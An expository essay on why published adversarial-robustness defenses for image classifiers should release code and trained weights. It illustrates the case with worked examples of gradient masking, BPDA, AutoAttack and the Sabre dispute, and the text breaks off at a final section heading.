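# Releasing code and trained models with published robustness defenses, and what it does for independent security analysis

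## Published defenses, outside attacks and the request for code and models

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Researchers described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and much of the work since then has used image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. A defense is a training method, added component or detector meant to keep the model correct under attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) cites a count of more than 3,000 papers on the subject and adds that it is often unclear which defenses improve anything. Many defenses failed soon after publication, when other researchers attacked them.

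Researchers who propose a new defense therefore face a standing request to publish both the source code and the trained model, meaning the file of learned numbers (the weights) that produced the paper's results. Independent researchers can then try to break the defense without first having to rebuild it from the paper's description.

### A small example

CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and aeroplanes. Every pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. Suppose an attacker can change each value by up to 8 in either direction, which leaves a picture that looks the same to a person. The software page for Croce and colleagues' benchmark lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of the test pictures correctly when they are unaltered and 0.00% under this attack.

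An attacker with the model's weights can compute a gradient, which gives for each pixel value how fast the model's error would grow if that value rose a little. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, changes every value slightly in the direction that raises the error, brings any value that has moved too far back to within 8 steps of the original, and repeats. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ran attacks of this family for 100 to 10,000 rounds.

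The limit of 8 steps is part of the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, since without one there may be no experiment that could contradict the claim of robustness. The threat model also determines what counts as a break. If the defense is claimed to work only against changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be useful research, but it does not refute the claim. White-box access means full knowledge of the defense, including its code and weights, while an attacker with black-box access can at most send inputs and see the outputs.

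The strongest white-box attacks follow gradients, so a defense can look good merely by making the gradients useless. Thermometer encoding, a defense from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, for example, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient gives an attacker no direction to follow, even though the adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking, and the remedy is an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defense. Athalye and colleagues ran the encoded network forwards as normal but replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. The encoding's inventors had also designed an attack for it, and they reported 80% accuracy against that attack after some extra training on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues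 reproduced the 80%, then used the ramp and got 30%.

### Why the authors' own test is weak evidence

Write $f_\theta$ for a classifier with weights $\theta$, and $\Delta$ for the set of changes that the threat model allows. Robust accuracy is the share of the $n$ test inputs that the classifier gets right under every change in $\Delta$:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta \in \Delta}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

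Here $y_i$ is the correct label of input $x_i$, and the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody knows how to compute that minimum for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that for the common kinds of limit the problem is NP-hard (roughly, no fast general method is known or expected) even with a single layer. What a researcher can do is run an attack $A$, which picks one allowed change $\delta_A(x_i)$ for each input, and count the survivors:

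$$R_A(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(x_i+\delta_A(x_i)) = y_i\right]$$

No single change can do more damage than the worst one, so every term in the second sum is at least as large as its counterpart in the first, and $R_A(\theta) \ge R(\theta)$ for any attack. The robust accuracy reported in a defense paper is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Further attacks can only lower the best available estimate or leave it unchanged. Certified methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but Croce and colleagues warn that this bound is often well below the true value.

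Several attacks together give a tighter upper bound on a model's robustness than any one of them, provided the researcher combines the results properly. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, pointed out that researchers tended to list an error rate for each attack and quote the highest. He proposed instead to count the model as failing on an input if any attack in the set fools it on that input.

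Croce and colleagues give a demonstration small enough to follow by hand, on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures and a model with a well-regarded defense. The model gets 46 of the 50 right when nobody interferes. A plain gradient attack leaves 58% standing, or 29 pictures. A better-tuned one fools the model on 19 of the 46, which leaves 27, and a second attack then fools it on one of those 27, which leaves 26, or 52%. The model was the same throughout. (Fifty pictures are a small sample; over the full test set the benchmark gives this model 59.53%.)

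A gap of six percentage points would be tolerable, but the gap is sometimes far larger. One published defense had a reported accuracy under attack of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, lowered it to 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues restarted one of the four attacks from 30 random points instead of one, it fell to 7.40%, so this simple change removed more than half of the remaining accuracy.

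*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of attacks that gave lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one of 49 cases. The difference was larger than 10% in 13 cases and larger than 30% in 8. Most of the reported figures were therefore mild overestimates, and a sizeable minority were badly wrong. Because AutoAttack doesn't adapt to individual defenses, its own figures are also only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

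Readers cannot tell from the reported numbers alone which defenses will withstand stronger attacks. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between its true risk under attack and the risk that the attack reveals. A high score can therefore come from low risk or from high obscurity. On CIFAR-10, with the same limit of 8 steps on pixel changes, the paper reports 75% accuracy for the PixelDefend defense under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation, and 47% for adversarial training (training the network on attacked pictures). Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend's accuracy fell below 10%, while that of adversarial training hardly changed. Athalye and colleagues also measured 47% for adversarial training, using different attacks.

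Authors often misjudge how robust their own defenses are, partly because, as Athalye and colleagues observe, an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to show that there is none. The choice of attack also contributes, since existing attacks were developed against existing defenses and almost any new feature in a defense will make them fail. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this to changing a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places so that it shifts them by 14, which defeats the old method of decryption but makes the cipher no safer.

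Some evaluations also contain plain mistakes, which are unusually hard to notice because a failed attack can mean either that the defense works or that the attack code has a bug. Some of these mistakes are visible in the published results. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a defense called Sabre, whose results on a speech dataset show 83.57% accuracy with no attack and 95.68% under a 20-step gradient attack. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so a correct worst-case evaluation cannot show higher accuracy under attack than without one.

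Authors can catch some evaluation errors themselves. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test in which they modify their defense so that it certainly has adversarial examples, then run their original attack on it. If the attack finds none, its failure against the real defense is weak evidence of robustness. The test is sensible, but passing it rules out only one way the evaluation could be wrong, and the measured robustness is still only an upper bound. The most informative test of a robustness claim is an attack by someone with different ideas and no stake in the result.

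### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security researchers have a rule, set out by Kerckhoffs in 1883, about how much an attacker should be allowed to know. As Carlini and colleagues state it, the defender should assume that the attacker has complete knowledge of how the defense works. Cryptographers, for example, keep their keys secret but assume that everybody knows the algorithm. The opposite policy is called security through obscurity. A defender may still keep a few small things secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, if they are easy to replace and hard to extract.

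The principle concerns what to assume about an attacker and does not oblige anyone to publish, but it removes the most natural objection to publishing. If authors claim that their defense holds against an attacker who has the code and the weights, releasing both gives attackers nothing beyond what the claim already assumed they had. The white-box claim was false if release would ruin the defense.

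The argument is somewhat stronger for code than for weights. Athalye and colleagues think any compelling threat model must at least give the attacker knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query it. Weights are not on that list, so researchers who claim only black-box protection could accept this minimum and still withhold their weights, but most researchers in this literature claim stronger protection.

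### How the request took shape

The wording of the request developed over about fifteen months, in texts by an overlapping group of people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) studies ten detectors of adversarial examples and ends with five recommendations, the last of which is headed "Release source code". Carlini and Wagner want others to be able to build on the work. Having had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors, they complain that withholding code "hinders future security analysis". Their recommendation covers only code and doesn't mention trained models.

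The following year, Athalye and colleagues put the request under a different heading, "Make specific, testable claims". Their example of a complete claim gives an accuracy (90%), a limit on the changes (0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 steps out of 255) and a level of access (full white-box). Nobody can test such a claim unless the authors have specified the defense completely, including every setting. They call releasing code and a pre-trained model alongside the paper "perhaps the most useful method of making testable claims". Release had been mainly a way to help colleagues in 2017, but it was now part of stating a claim clearly, and it covered the trained model as well as the code. The idea had not quite settled, though, since Carlini's web page of May 2018 covers attacks and sanity checks at some length but has no item on releasing a defense.

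The fullest version came in February 2019, when Carlini and colleagues gave code and models a subsection of their own and an entry in their checklist. They ask for:

- the full source code of the defense
- the pre-trained model, and specifically the one that the authors evaluated in the paper, as far as the numerical software permits
- a clear installation guide that includes all dependencies (the other software that the code needs)
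- a one-line script that runs the whole defense, end to end, on a given input

They regard the source code as the definitive reference for the algorithm because conference papers are often limited to eight pages, and a complete description may not fit. The trained model should be released too, because some researchers cannot afford to train it again. A different model is much less useful, since an outsider's results may then disagree with the paper's for no interesting reason. The simple script is for newcomers, who want correct code that handles one input, whereas developers usually write code to get through a large evaluation quickly. The script needs to run the whole defense because the same checklist calls for attacks on the full defense.

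"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" (2019) lists the request under "Common Severe Flaws", where an error probably means the evaluation is beyond repair. Yet it also describes the checklist's items as "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. The second description seems to fit release better, because withholding the code doesn't make a robustness figure false, though it does make any error in the figure harder to expose. The paper says that release helps ensure the "eventual correctness" of an evaluation, but presents this as a strong belief based on experience, without a measurement to support it.

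### Recommended, declared or required

All three texts only recommend release, so authors who ignore them may lose the trust of some readers but face no other consequence. A conference can go further and require authors to declare, when they submit, whether they will release code and models, though an author who honestly answers "no" still complies. Release can also be a condition of accepting a paper or listing a model. People may call any of these a norm, but they put very different pressure on an author who would rather not release.

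RobustBench, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as the most widely used standardized benchmark in the field, sets conditions for listing a model. Croce and colleagues accept a new entry if the model meets certain technical restrictions, a public paper describes the method, and the authors share the model's checkpoints, meaning its saved weights. They will list a model temporarily without checkpoints, but they mark the result as unverified and may delete it later.

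However, authors need not share their weights publicly. They can send them privately to the organisers, who add the result to the leaderboard and do not pass the weights on. The condition therefore ensures that the organisers can run a standard attack independently of the authors, but someone else with a better attack may still have no weights to download. The conditions do not require training code, which was part of Carlini and Wagner's only request in 2017.

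## What released code gives an outside analyst

An outside analyst evaluating a defense usually gets a working copy, checks that it reproduces the paper's numbers, works out why ordinary attacks fail on it, writes an attack that avoids that obstacle, and reports the result under the paper's threat model. Released code removes most of the work of getting a working copy, makes the later steps easier, and makes a successful attack much harder to dispute.

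### An analysis from start to finish

Carlini and Wagner followed this process in 2017 with ten detectors from seven papers. A detector is meant to flag altered pictures so that the system can reject them instead of trying to label them correctly. One of the ten withstood their first attempt to break it.

This detector uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network. It runs the network about 30 times on the same picture, with different units off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Its inventors hoped that a natural picture would get the same label every time and that an adversarial example often would not. Write $F_r(x)$ for the class probabilities from run $r$ and $L$ for the number of runs. The score is then the variance of the outputs, added up over the classes:

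$$U(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}\lVert F_r(x)\rVert^2 - \Big\lVert \frac{1}{L}\sum_{r=1}^{L}F_r(x)\Big\rVert^2$$

The detector rejects a picture when $U(x)$ is above a threshold.

Carlini and Wagner first ran the detector against two older, weaker attacks on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of handwritten digits. It caught 96% of the adversarial examples and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of the natural pictures. A check like this has to come first, because an analyst learns nothing about the original from a copy that performs badly from the start. They then tried a stronger attack that ignored the detector, which still caught 75% of the resulting adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

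The next step was an attack aimed at the detector itself. Their method searches for an altered picture $x'$ that minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the network moves towards the attacker's chosen wrong label, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between the two. Carlini and Wagner had beaten other detectors by treating "adversarial" as one more class and attacking the combined network. This detector still caught 60% of the resulting adversarial examples. A defender who had designed this attack in good faith could easily have stopped there and reported the 60% as evidence that the detector works.

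They looked for the reason instead, and found it in a detail of the arithmetic. The detector computes its score from probabilities, whereas their attack was built to work on logits, the raw scores that the network's last step turns into probabilities. Probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude during the search and logits usually by only one, so no single value of $c$ kept the two terms in balance. Carlini and Wagner gave up the combined network. They fixed $K$ random choices of units, which gave them $K$ ordinary networks with logits $Z_1,\dots,Z_K$, and attacked all of them together:

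$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K}\ell_{Z_j}(x')$$

A picture that fools every one of these networks will very probably fool the detector's network whichever units it switches off, so the outputs agree and the score stays low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but it needed larger changes to the pictures. The changes were nearly visible on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 they were five times larger but still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner consider this detector the only one of the ten that they did not completely break.

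A single line of code determines whether a score is computed from probabilities or logits. A detailed paper may mention the choice, but an analyst working from eight pages of text can't count on that, and one who guesses wrong may study an obstacle that the real defense doesn't have.

Some signs of masked gradients are visible without the code. Athalye and colleagues list several, and one appears in the published results for thermometer encoding. The white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, while adversarial examples made on a different model cut it to 67%. An attacker with full knowledge can use those same examples, so the white-box attack should have lowered accuracy at least as much. Other signs appear only in particular experiments. Random search may find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, or a one-step attack may do better than a repeated one. If a paper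 doesn't report these experiments, an outsider needs a working copy of the defense to run them.

When the obstacle is a component with no useful gradient, the usual remedy is the one behind the smooth ramp used against thermometer encoding. Athalye and colleagues call the general method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Suppose a defense cleans each picture with a function $g$ before passing it to a classifier $f$. A gradient attack needs the derivative of $f(g(x))$, and so also the derivative of $g$, which may be zero almost everywhere or not exist at all. But the cleaned picture is supposed to look like the original, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

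$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

As with the ramp, the attacker uses the substitute only to compute the gradient. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more rounds. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in the forward pass as well was completely ineffective against PixelDefend and many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

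To use BPDA, the analyst has to judge which component blocks the gradient and choose a similar function that has a usable gradient. If the analyst applies BPDA to a component whose gradient was already usable, it can replace a good direction with a bad one, and the attack will then fail for a reason unrelated to the defense.

### The cost of missing code

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt seven of the ten detectors after asking the authors for the code and not getting it. Their attacks then got past all ten. Five detectors added no robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

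The following year Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were the accepted papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. One of the nine presents a way to detect adversarial examples and, according to its authors, was not intended as a defense. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defense's design. The team broke six of these completely and one partly. Complete source code was available for four of the nine when the team wrote its paper.

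| Defense | Test pictures | What spoiled the gradient | Complete code | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | step without a useful gradient | no | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | CIFAR-10 | step without a useful gradient | yes | 5% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | step without a useful gradient | yes | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | randomness | no | 0% |
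| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | randomness | yes | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | very long computation | no | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | very long computation | no | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | nothing found | yes | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | nothing found | no | 15% |

The accuracies are not comparable across rows because the pictures and size limits differ. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is much harder than the other two datasets. For thermometer encoding, input transformations and PixelDefend, the accuracies are for the defense alone, without the adversarial training that its authors also suggested adding. The accuracies in the last two rows are low, but Athalye and colleagues could not reduce what either paper had claimed.

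Missing code did not protect these defenses. Attacks completely broke three of the four defenses with complete code and three of the five without it, and partly broke a fourth in the second group, Defense-GAN. Nine cases are far too few to compare rates, but a sufficiently determined team could evidently manage without the code, though it took longer.

Carlini and colleagues put a figure on that price in a footnote to their 2019 guidance: the team behind the ICLR study spent five times longer on re-implementing the defenses than on evaluating the results. Two members of that team also wrote the guidance, so the figure is first-hand, though it comes without hours or a breakdown by defense. Call the evaluation time for one defense $E$. Rebuilding takes $5E$, and the whole analysis takes $6E$. With released code the analyst still needs some time $S$ to install the software and understand it,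 so the work shrinks by a factor of

$$\frac{5E+E}{E+S} = \frac{6E}{E+S} \le 6$$

Released code therefore reduces the analyst's time by at most a factor of six, and only if setup takes no time. If getting the code to run takes as long as the evaluation, the factor is three. The saving for the whole study would also have been smaller, because four of the nine defenses already had code. If the fivefold ratio applies only to the other five and every evaluation takes the same time $E$, the study took $4E + 5\times 6E = 34E$. With code for all nine, it would have taken $9E$, which is a saving of a factor of about 3.8 before any setup time.

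All of this rests on one team's estimate, and that team was unusually quick at finding attacks. An analyst who needs several weeks to see why a defense resists attack would spend a smaller share of the project on rebuilding, so released code would save proportionally less time, though that analyst may also be slower at rebuilding. It seems fair to estimate that released code speeds up an analysis by a factor of two to six. Even at the lower end, rebuilding takes a lot of time and produces no new knowledge about the defense.

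Analysts can at least avoid repeating each other's work by releasing their own code. Athalye and colleagues published their own versions of the defenses with the attacks, so anyone who wanted to check or extend the results could start from that code.

### Breaking a copy

If an attack succeeds on a rebuilt defense, either the defense is weak or the copy lacks something the original has. The original authors will naturally suspect the copy, and the analyst often cannot rule out that it is at fault.

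PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable a picture is, to move each incoming picture towards a more probable one. Athalye and colleagues used a related network, PixelCNN++, because a trained one was available, and converted its output to the form they needed. Their attack reduced accuracy from 95% to 9%. The substitution is unlikely to account for so large a drop, and Uesato and colleagues also got PixelDefend below 10% with other attacks. Still, the defense that Athalye and colleagues broke was not exactly the one the PixelDefend paper described.

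The best protection against mistakes in a copy of a defense is to reproduce the published results before attacking it. With the input transformations, for example, Athalye and colleagues used a different classifier from the original, reproduced those results with it, and then reduced its accuracy to 0%. Matching results rule out gross mistakes, but the copy could still lack a component that matters only under a stronger attack, because leaving it out wouldn't change the original numbers.

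Authors can also respond to a successful attack without disputing that the analyst copied their defense accurately. Image quilting, one of the input transformations, reassembles a picture from small patches of clean ones. Its authors told Athalye and colleagues that the defense might be stronger against an attacker who didn't know exactly how the quilting was done. That may well be true, but it concerns a different threat model, and an analyst can respond by stating which one the attack assumed. The objection that the analyst left something out is harder to answer, since only the authors know what the complete defense contains. Releasing the complete defense should remove this objection, because the analyst can then attack the authors' own files, but it was still raised in the case of Sabre.

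### Sabre

*Sabre* (Diallo and Patras, 2024) proposed protecting classifiers by filtering adversarial noise out of the input and then reconstructing the input. The paper appeared at IEEE S&P 2024, a top computer security conference. On 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference, Nicholas Carlini published a paper attacking the defense and a longer account of the episode. By his own count, he had broken more than 30 published defenses before this one.

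The first problem was visible to anyone who read the paper. As Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Sabre's figures show over 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who can change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). No defense can achieve this. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of middle grey, so the attacker can turn any digit into the same plain grey picture $g$. The classifier has to give $g$ some label, and it will be right only for the digits that really have that label. In the notation of the previous section,

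$$R(\theta) \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f_\theta(g)=y_i\right] \approx 10\%$$

because there are ten digits in roughly equal numbers. The bound holds for every model and every method of training. Carlini adds that the same conference had accepted a paper the year before in which attackers could change each pixel by 2.5, on a scale that ends at 1, and still succeeded only about 30% of the time.

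Diallo and Patras defended the other impossible result, higher accuracy on speech under attack than without it, by saying that the defense had removed noise from the inputs. The filter may do that, but an attacker can always leave the inputs unchanged, so this explanation doesn't make the evaluation valid.

The paper alone was enough to show that the evaluation had gone wrong, but Carlini needed the code to find out where, and how robust Sabre really was. The cause was one line in the public code, which passed Sabre's transformation of the input through a BPDA wrapper, so the attack followed a substitute gradient instead of the real one. When he removed the wrapper and left the transformation unchanged, accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The transformation therefore had usable gradients, and the substitute had kept the attack from using them. No reader could have found this error in the text,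 and a statement that the evaluation used BPDA would, if anything, have looked like good practice.

Diallo and Patras answered that the first release of the code had been incomplete, and they published a second version. Carlini accepts such corrections, since researchers often introduce bugs when they tidy code for release, but he objects that the new version contained a component that the paper had never described, which rounds the input. In the lines he reprints, the number of decimal places depends on a setting called eps, the customary name for the limit on the attacker's changes. With the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, the formula gives no decimals, so every value becomes 0 or 1, and a black pixel that an attacker has brightened to 0.3 goes back to black. With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, it gives one decimal, and the rounding can help the attacker, because moving a value from 0.54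 to 0.56 changes the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6.

Rounding is a step function, much like thermometer encoding, so a gradient computed through it is of little use. BPDA was appropriate here, but the second version of the evaluation didn't apply it to the rounding. The first version had made a different mistake, using BPDA where it didn't belong. Carlini added a BPDA wrapper around the rounding, again by changing one line. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, this brought robust accuracy "below baseline levels", and the baseline in Sabre's own MNIST comparison is a network with no defense.

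Around late March, about six weeks before he published, Carlini sent this second attack to the authors. They replied that the fix was incomplete and needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. He asked what the adjustment was. He wrote six times over the six weeks but received no code, no description of the change and no indication of where the paper described it. He then asked the conference's program chairs for help, but several exchanges with them produced nothing new, and he published what he had.

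The third version arrived on 27 May, three weeks after publication, and changed about 300 lines of the repository. Again, the paper described none of the changes. This time Carlini disabled one line while the attack was running, and accuracy went back to 0%. This is a valid attack because an attacker may compute gradients on any simplified copy of the defense, provided that the resulting adversarial examples fool the complete defense. He revised the attack paper the same day and again on 1 July.

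Diallo and Patras said they left the extra rounding step out of the paper because it was not fundamental to the method and conference papers have limited space. Carlini replies that if Sabre is secure without the rounding, the first attack should have failed, and if it needs the rounding, the paper should have described it. This seems right. Lack of space is a real difficulty, and Carlini and colleagues cited it in 2019 as a reason to release code. But released code can only fill the gaps in a paper if it is the code that the authors evaluated.

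Carlini prints the first two edits in full, so anyone with the matching versions of the repository can repeat them. The emails, the waiting and the authors' explanations, however, come from his account, and he was a party to the dispute and openly exasperated by it. The technical findings don't depend on either side's conduct in March and April.

Without released code, this dispute would probably have gone worse for the outsider. Someone who rebuilt Sabre from the paper would have left out the rounding, because the paper doesn't mention it. After a successful attack, the authors could have said, truthfully, that the copy was incomplete, and no outsider could have judged how much that mattered. The public repository let Carlini attack the authors' own files and point to the exact line. That did not settle the dispute, because the authors could replace the files, and each new version made the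 previous attack out of date. During the six weeks of waiting, no outsider could obtain the current version.

Under the definition Athalye and colleagues gave in 2018, an adaptive attack must come after a defense is completely specified, and any later change to the defense calls for a new attack designed with knowledge of the change. An evaluation therefore applies to only one version of a defense. A robustness figure in a paper is useful to outsiders only if they can get the version that produced it, and a repository that its owners can quietly edit doesn't guarantee that. Authors could easily fix this by naming in the paper the exact version they evaluated (common version-control software gives each one a unique identifier) and keeping that version available unchanged. They could still repair a broken defense afterwards, but the repaired version would be a new defense with a new claim,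 and the earlier attack would still count against the old one.

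## What the trained model adds to the code

In many defenses, the code that runs the model contains nothing unusual. After adversarial training, for example, a network has the same architecture as an undefended one, and all its extra robustness is in the weights. The training code shows how the weights were trained, but an outsider who runs it will usually get different ones, because training starts from random values and goes through the images in random order.

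Call the authors' weights $\theta$ and the outsider's $\theta'$, and suppose the paper claims a robust accuracy of at least $r$. The outsider attacks the new model and measures $R_A(\theta')$. This is an upper bound on $R(\theta')$, but by itself it gives no bound on $R(\theta)$. To connect the two models, the outsider has to assume that two runs of the same code differ by at most some amount $s$ in robust accuracy. Then

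$$R(\theta)\ \le\ R(\theta') + s\ \le\ R_A(\theta') + s$$

and the experiment contradicts the claim only if $R_A(\theta') + s < r$. With the authors' own weights, $s$ is zero.

How much a missing trained model matters depends on the size of the drop in accuracy. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein retrained three models because they could not get the originals. One of these defenses had a reported accuracy under attack of 64.25%, and the retrained copy scored 0.00%. Two runs of the same code are unlikely to differ by 64 points, so the reported figure is hard to defend. For another defense, the reported figure was 47.98% and the copy scored 44.83%. That three-point gap could come from the stronger attack, the retraining or both, and further attacks on the copy cannot separate these causes.

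Many defense papers also make the broader claim that their training method reliably produces robust models, and a retrained copy is a fair test of that claim. If a careful run of the released code produces a weak model, that counts against the method even if $\theta$ itself is as robust as reported.

### The cost of training again

Ordinary training computes one gradient for each batch of images. Adversarial training first attacks the batch, computing one gradient for each of $K$ attack steps, and then computes one more to adjust the weights. It therefore needs $K+1$ gradients per batch, or 11 with the usual ten steps.

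The ratio in actual computation is slightly lower, because a gradient for the picture alone is cheaper than one for the weights. Count one forward run of the network as 1 unit. An ordinary training step then costs about 3 units and an attack step about 2, which gives a ratio of

$$\frac{2K+3}{3}\approx 7.7 \quad\text{for } K=10.$$

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted 27 units of computation per step for their training, nine times as many as ordinary training uses. Their method also compares the network's outputs on altered and unaltered pictures, which requires a few extra passes through the network. A model that would ordinarily take one day to train therefore takes about nine.

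The paper's best model reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. It trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic, and needed more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. The paper doesn't give a training time, but it estimates that reaching human-level robustness by scale alone would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 or MI300 processors. That is roughly $4.2\times10^{14}$ operations per second for each processor, and at this speed $10^{21}$ operations take 27 days on one of them. Real training runs rarely reach such speeds, so two or three months on one processor, or a week or two on a machine with eight, seems more realistic.

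Many university groups could retrain a model at this scale, but doing so takes a lot of computing before the analysis can begin, and an outsider would also have to obtain or generate about 300 million different synthetic pictures. Attacking the finished model takes far less computing. At its standard settings, AutoAttack needs at most the equivalent of about 9,000 forward runs per picture, or $9\times10^{7}$ for the 10,000 test pictures. Training took the equivalent of $27\times 5\times10^{8}\approx 1.4\times10^{10}$ forward runs, about 150 times as many. Someone who has the weights can skip the month of training and run the attack in a few hours.

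### How far a copy may differ

The right value of $s$ varies from defense to defense. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) found some of the top-performing techniques difficult to reproduce exactly, and they suspect that these techniques are sensitive to minor changes in the training setup. But some unplanned changes in training are harmless. The computers that Bartoldson and colleagues used stopped every job after 12 hours, and the restarted job took the pictures in a new random order, so the model saw some of them twice. A comparison with runs that resumed where they had stopped in the original order showed no notable difference in performance.

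Two teams that test the same weights can get very similar results. The software page for *AutoAttack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) lists four CIFAR-10 models by Gowal and colleagues, who reported figures of 65.87%, 62.76%, 57.14% and 56.82%. Using the public weights, Croce and Hein got 65.88%, 62.80%, 57.20% and 56.86%. The largest difference is 0.06 points, so almost any real disagreement about these models would be visible. The same page warns that some of its reported figures may come from different models trained with the same defense. For those entries, even a gap of several points is hard to interpret.

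### One attack on 49 models

With the trained weights, a small team can run the same test on a large share of a field's published defenses. One such test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth uses random search and needs only the model's outputs. Three of the four failed badly on at least one model, leaving accuracy at least 59 percentage points higher than the best attack did. The other, one of the two projected gradient descent attacks, was never more than 12 points behind the best.

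This attack did better because it measures error in a new way. The usual measure, cross-entropy, has the gradient

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla z_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, $p_i$ the corresponding probability and $y$ the correct class. When the model is almost certain, $p_y$ is close to 1, every coefficient is close to 0, and the computer may round the whole gradient to zero. Multiplying all the logits by 100 has this effect without changing a single decision. The new measure is a ratio of differences between logits, so any common factor cancels:

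$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. AutoAttack uses a variant that targets one wrong label at a time. One CIFAR-10 model classified 81.30% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy fell to 79.67% under the cross-entropy attack and to 41.16% under the new one. The original evaluation had reported 43.17% under attack, so it had already found a way around the problem.

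Training usually determines the size of the logits, so analysts can't find it by reading the code. A retrained copy may therefore mask its gradients more or less than the original, and an attack tuned on the copy may work differently on the original.

Croce and Hein recorded where they got each of the 49 models whose published figures they rechecked, and their tables allow a count:

| Source of the model | Models | Accuracy fell by more than 10 points |
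|---|---|---|
| Publicly available | 42 | 11 |
| Sent by the authors | 4 | 0 |
| Retrained from released code | 3 | 2 |

Of the 13 large corrections, 11 concern weights that anyone could download, so errors in reimplementing the defense can't explain them. Releasing a model is also not evidence of a sound evaluation, since about a quarter of the public models had figures more than 10 points too high. The other two groups are too small to compare with the first.

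A separate test covered nine entries for defenses that use randomness. The attack averaged 20 gradients at each step so that the noise would largely cancel. Six entries used public models and three used models sent by the authors. All nine figures fell, seven of them by more than 10 points.

The main tables on the software page later grew to 72 entries. Of these, 67 used public weights, two used weights from the authors, and three still used the retrained copies. The high share of public weights partly reflects how Croce and Hein built the list, because they added models as authors made them available.

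Weights also let an analyst look at individual failures. Bartoldson and colleagues saved the 2,629 altered pictures that their best model got wrong and showed them to three members of the team and to GPT-4. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original labels, because some showed no clear object and others looked like a different object. So a change of 8 steps per pixel can sometimes alter what a person sees, contrary to the threat model's assumption, and some of the model's errors are faults in the test. The sample of viewers was tiny and came from inside the team, but outsiders who have the weights can repeat the exercise. They need the weights because AutoAttack makes these pictures for one particular model.

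### Comparing defenses, and comparing kinds of access

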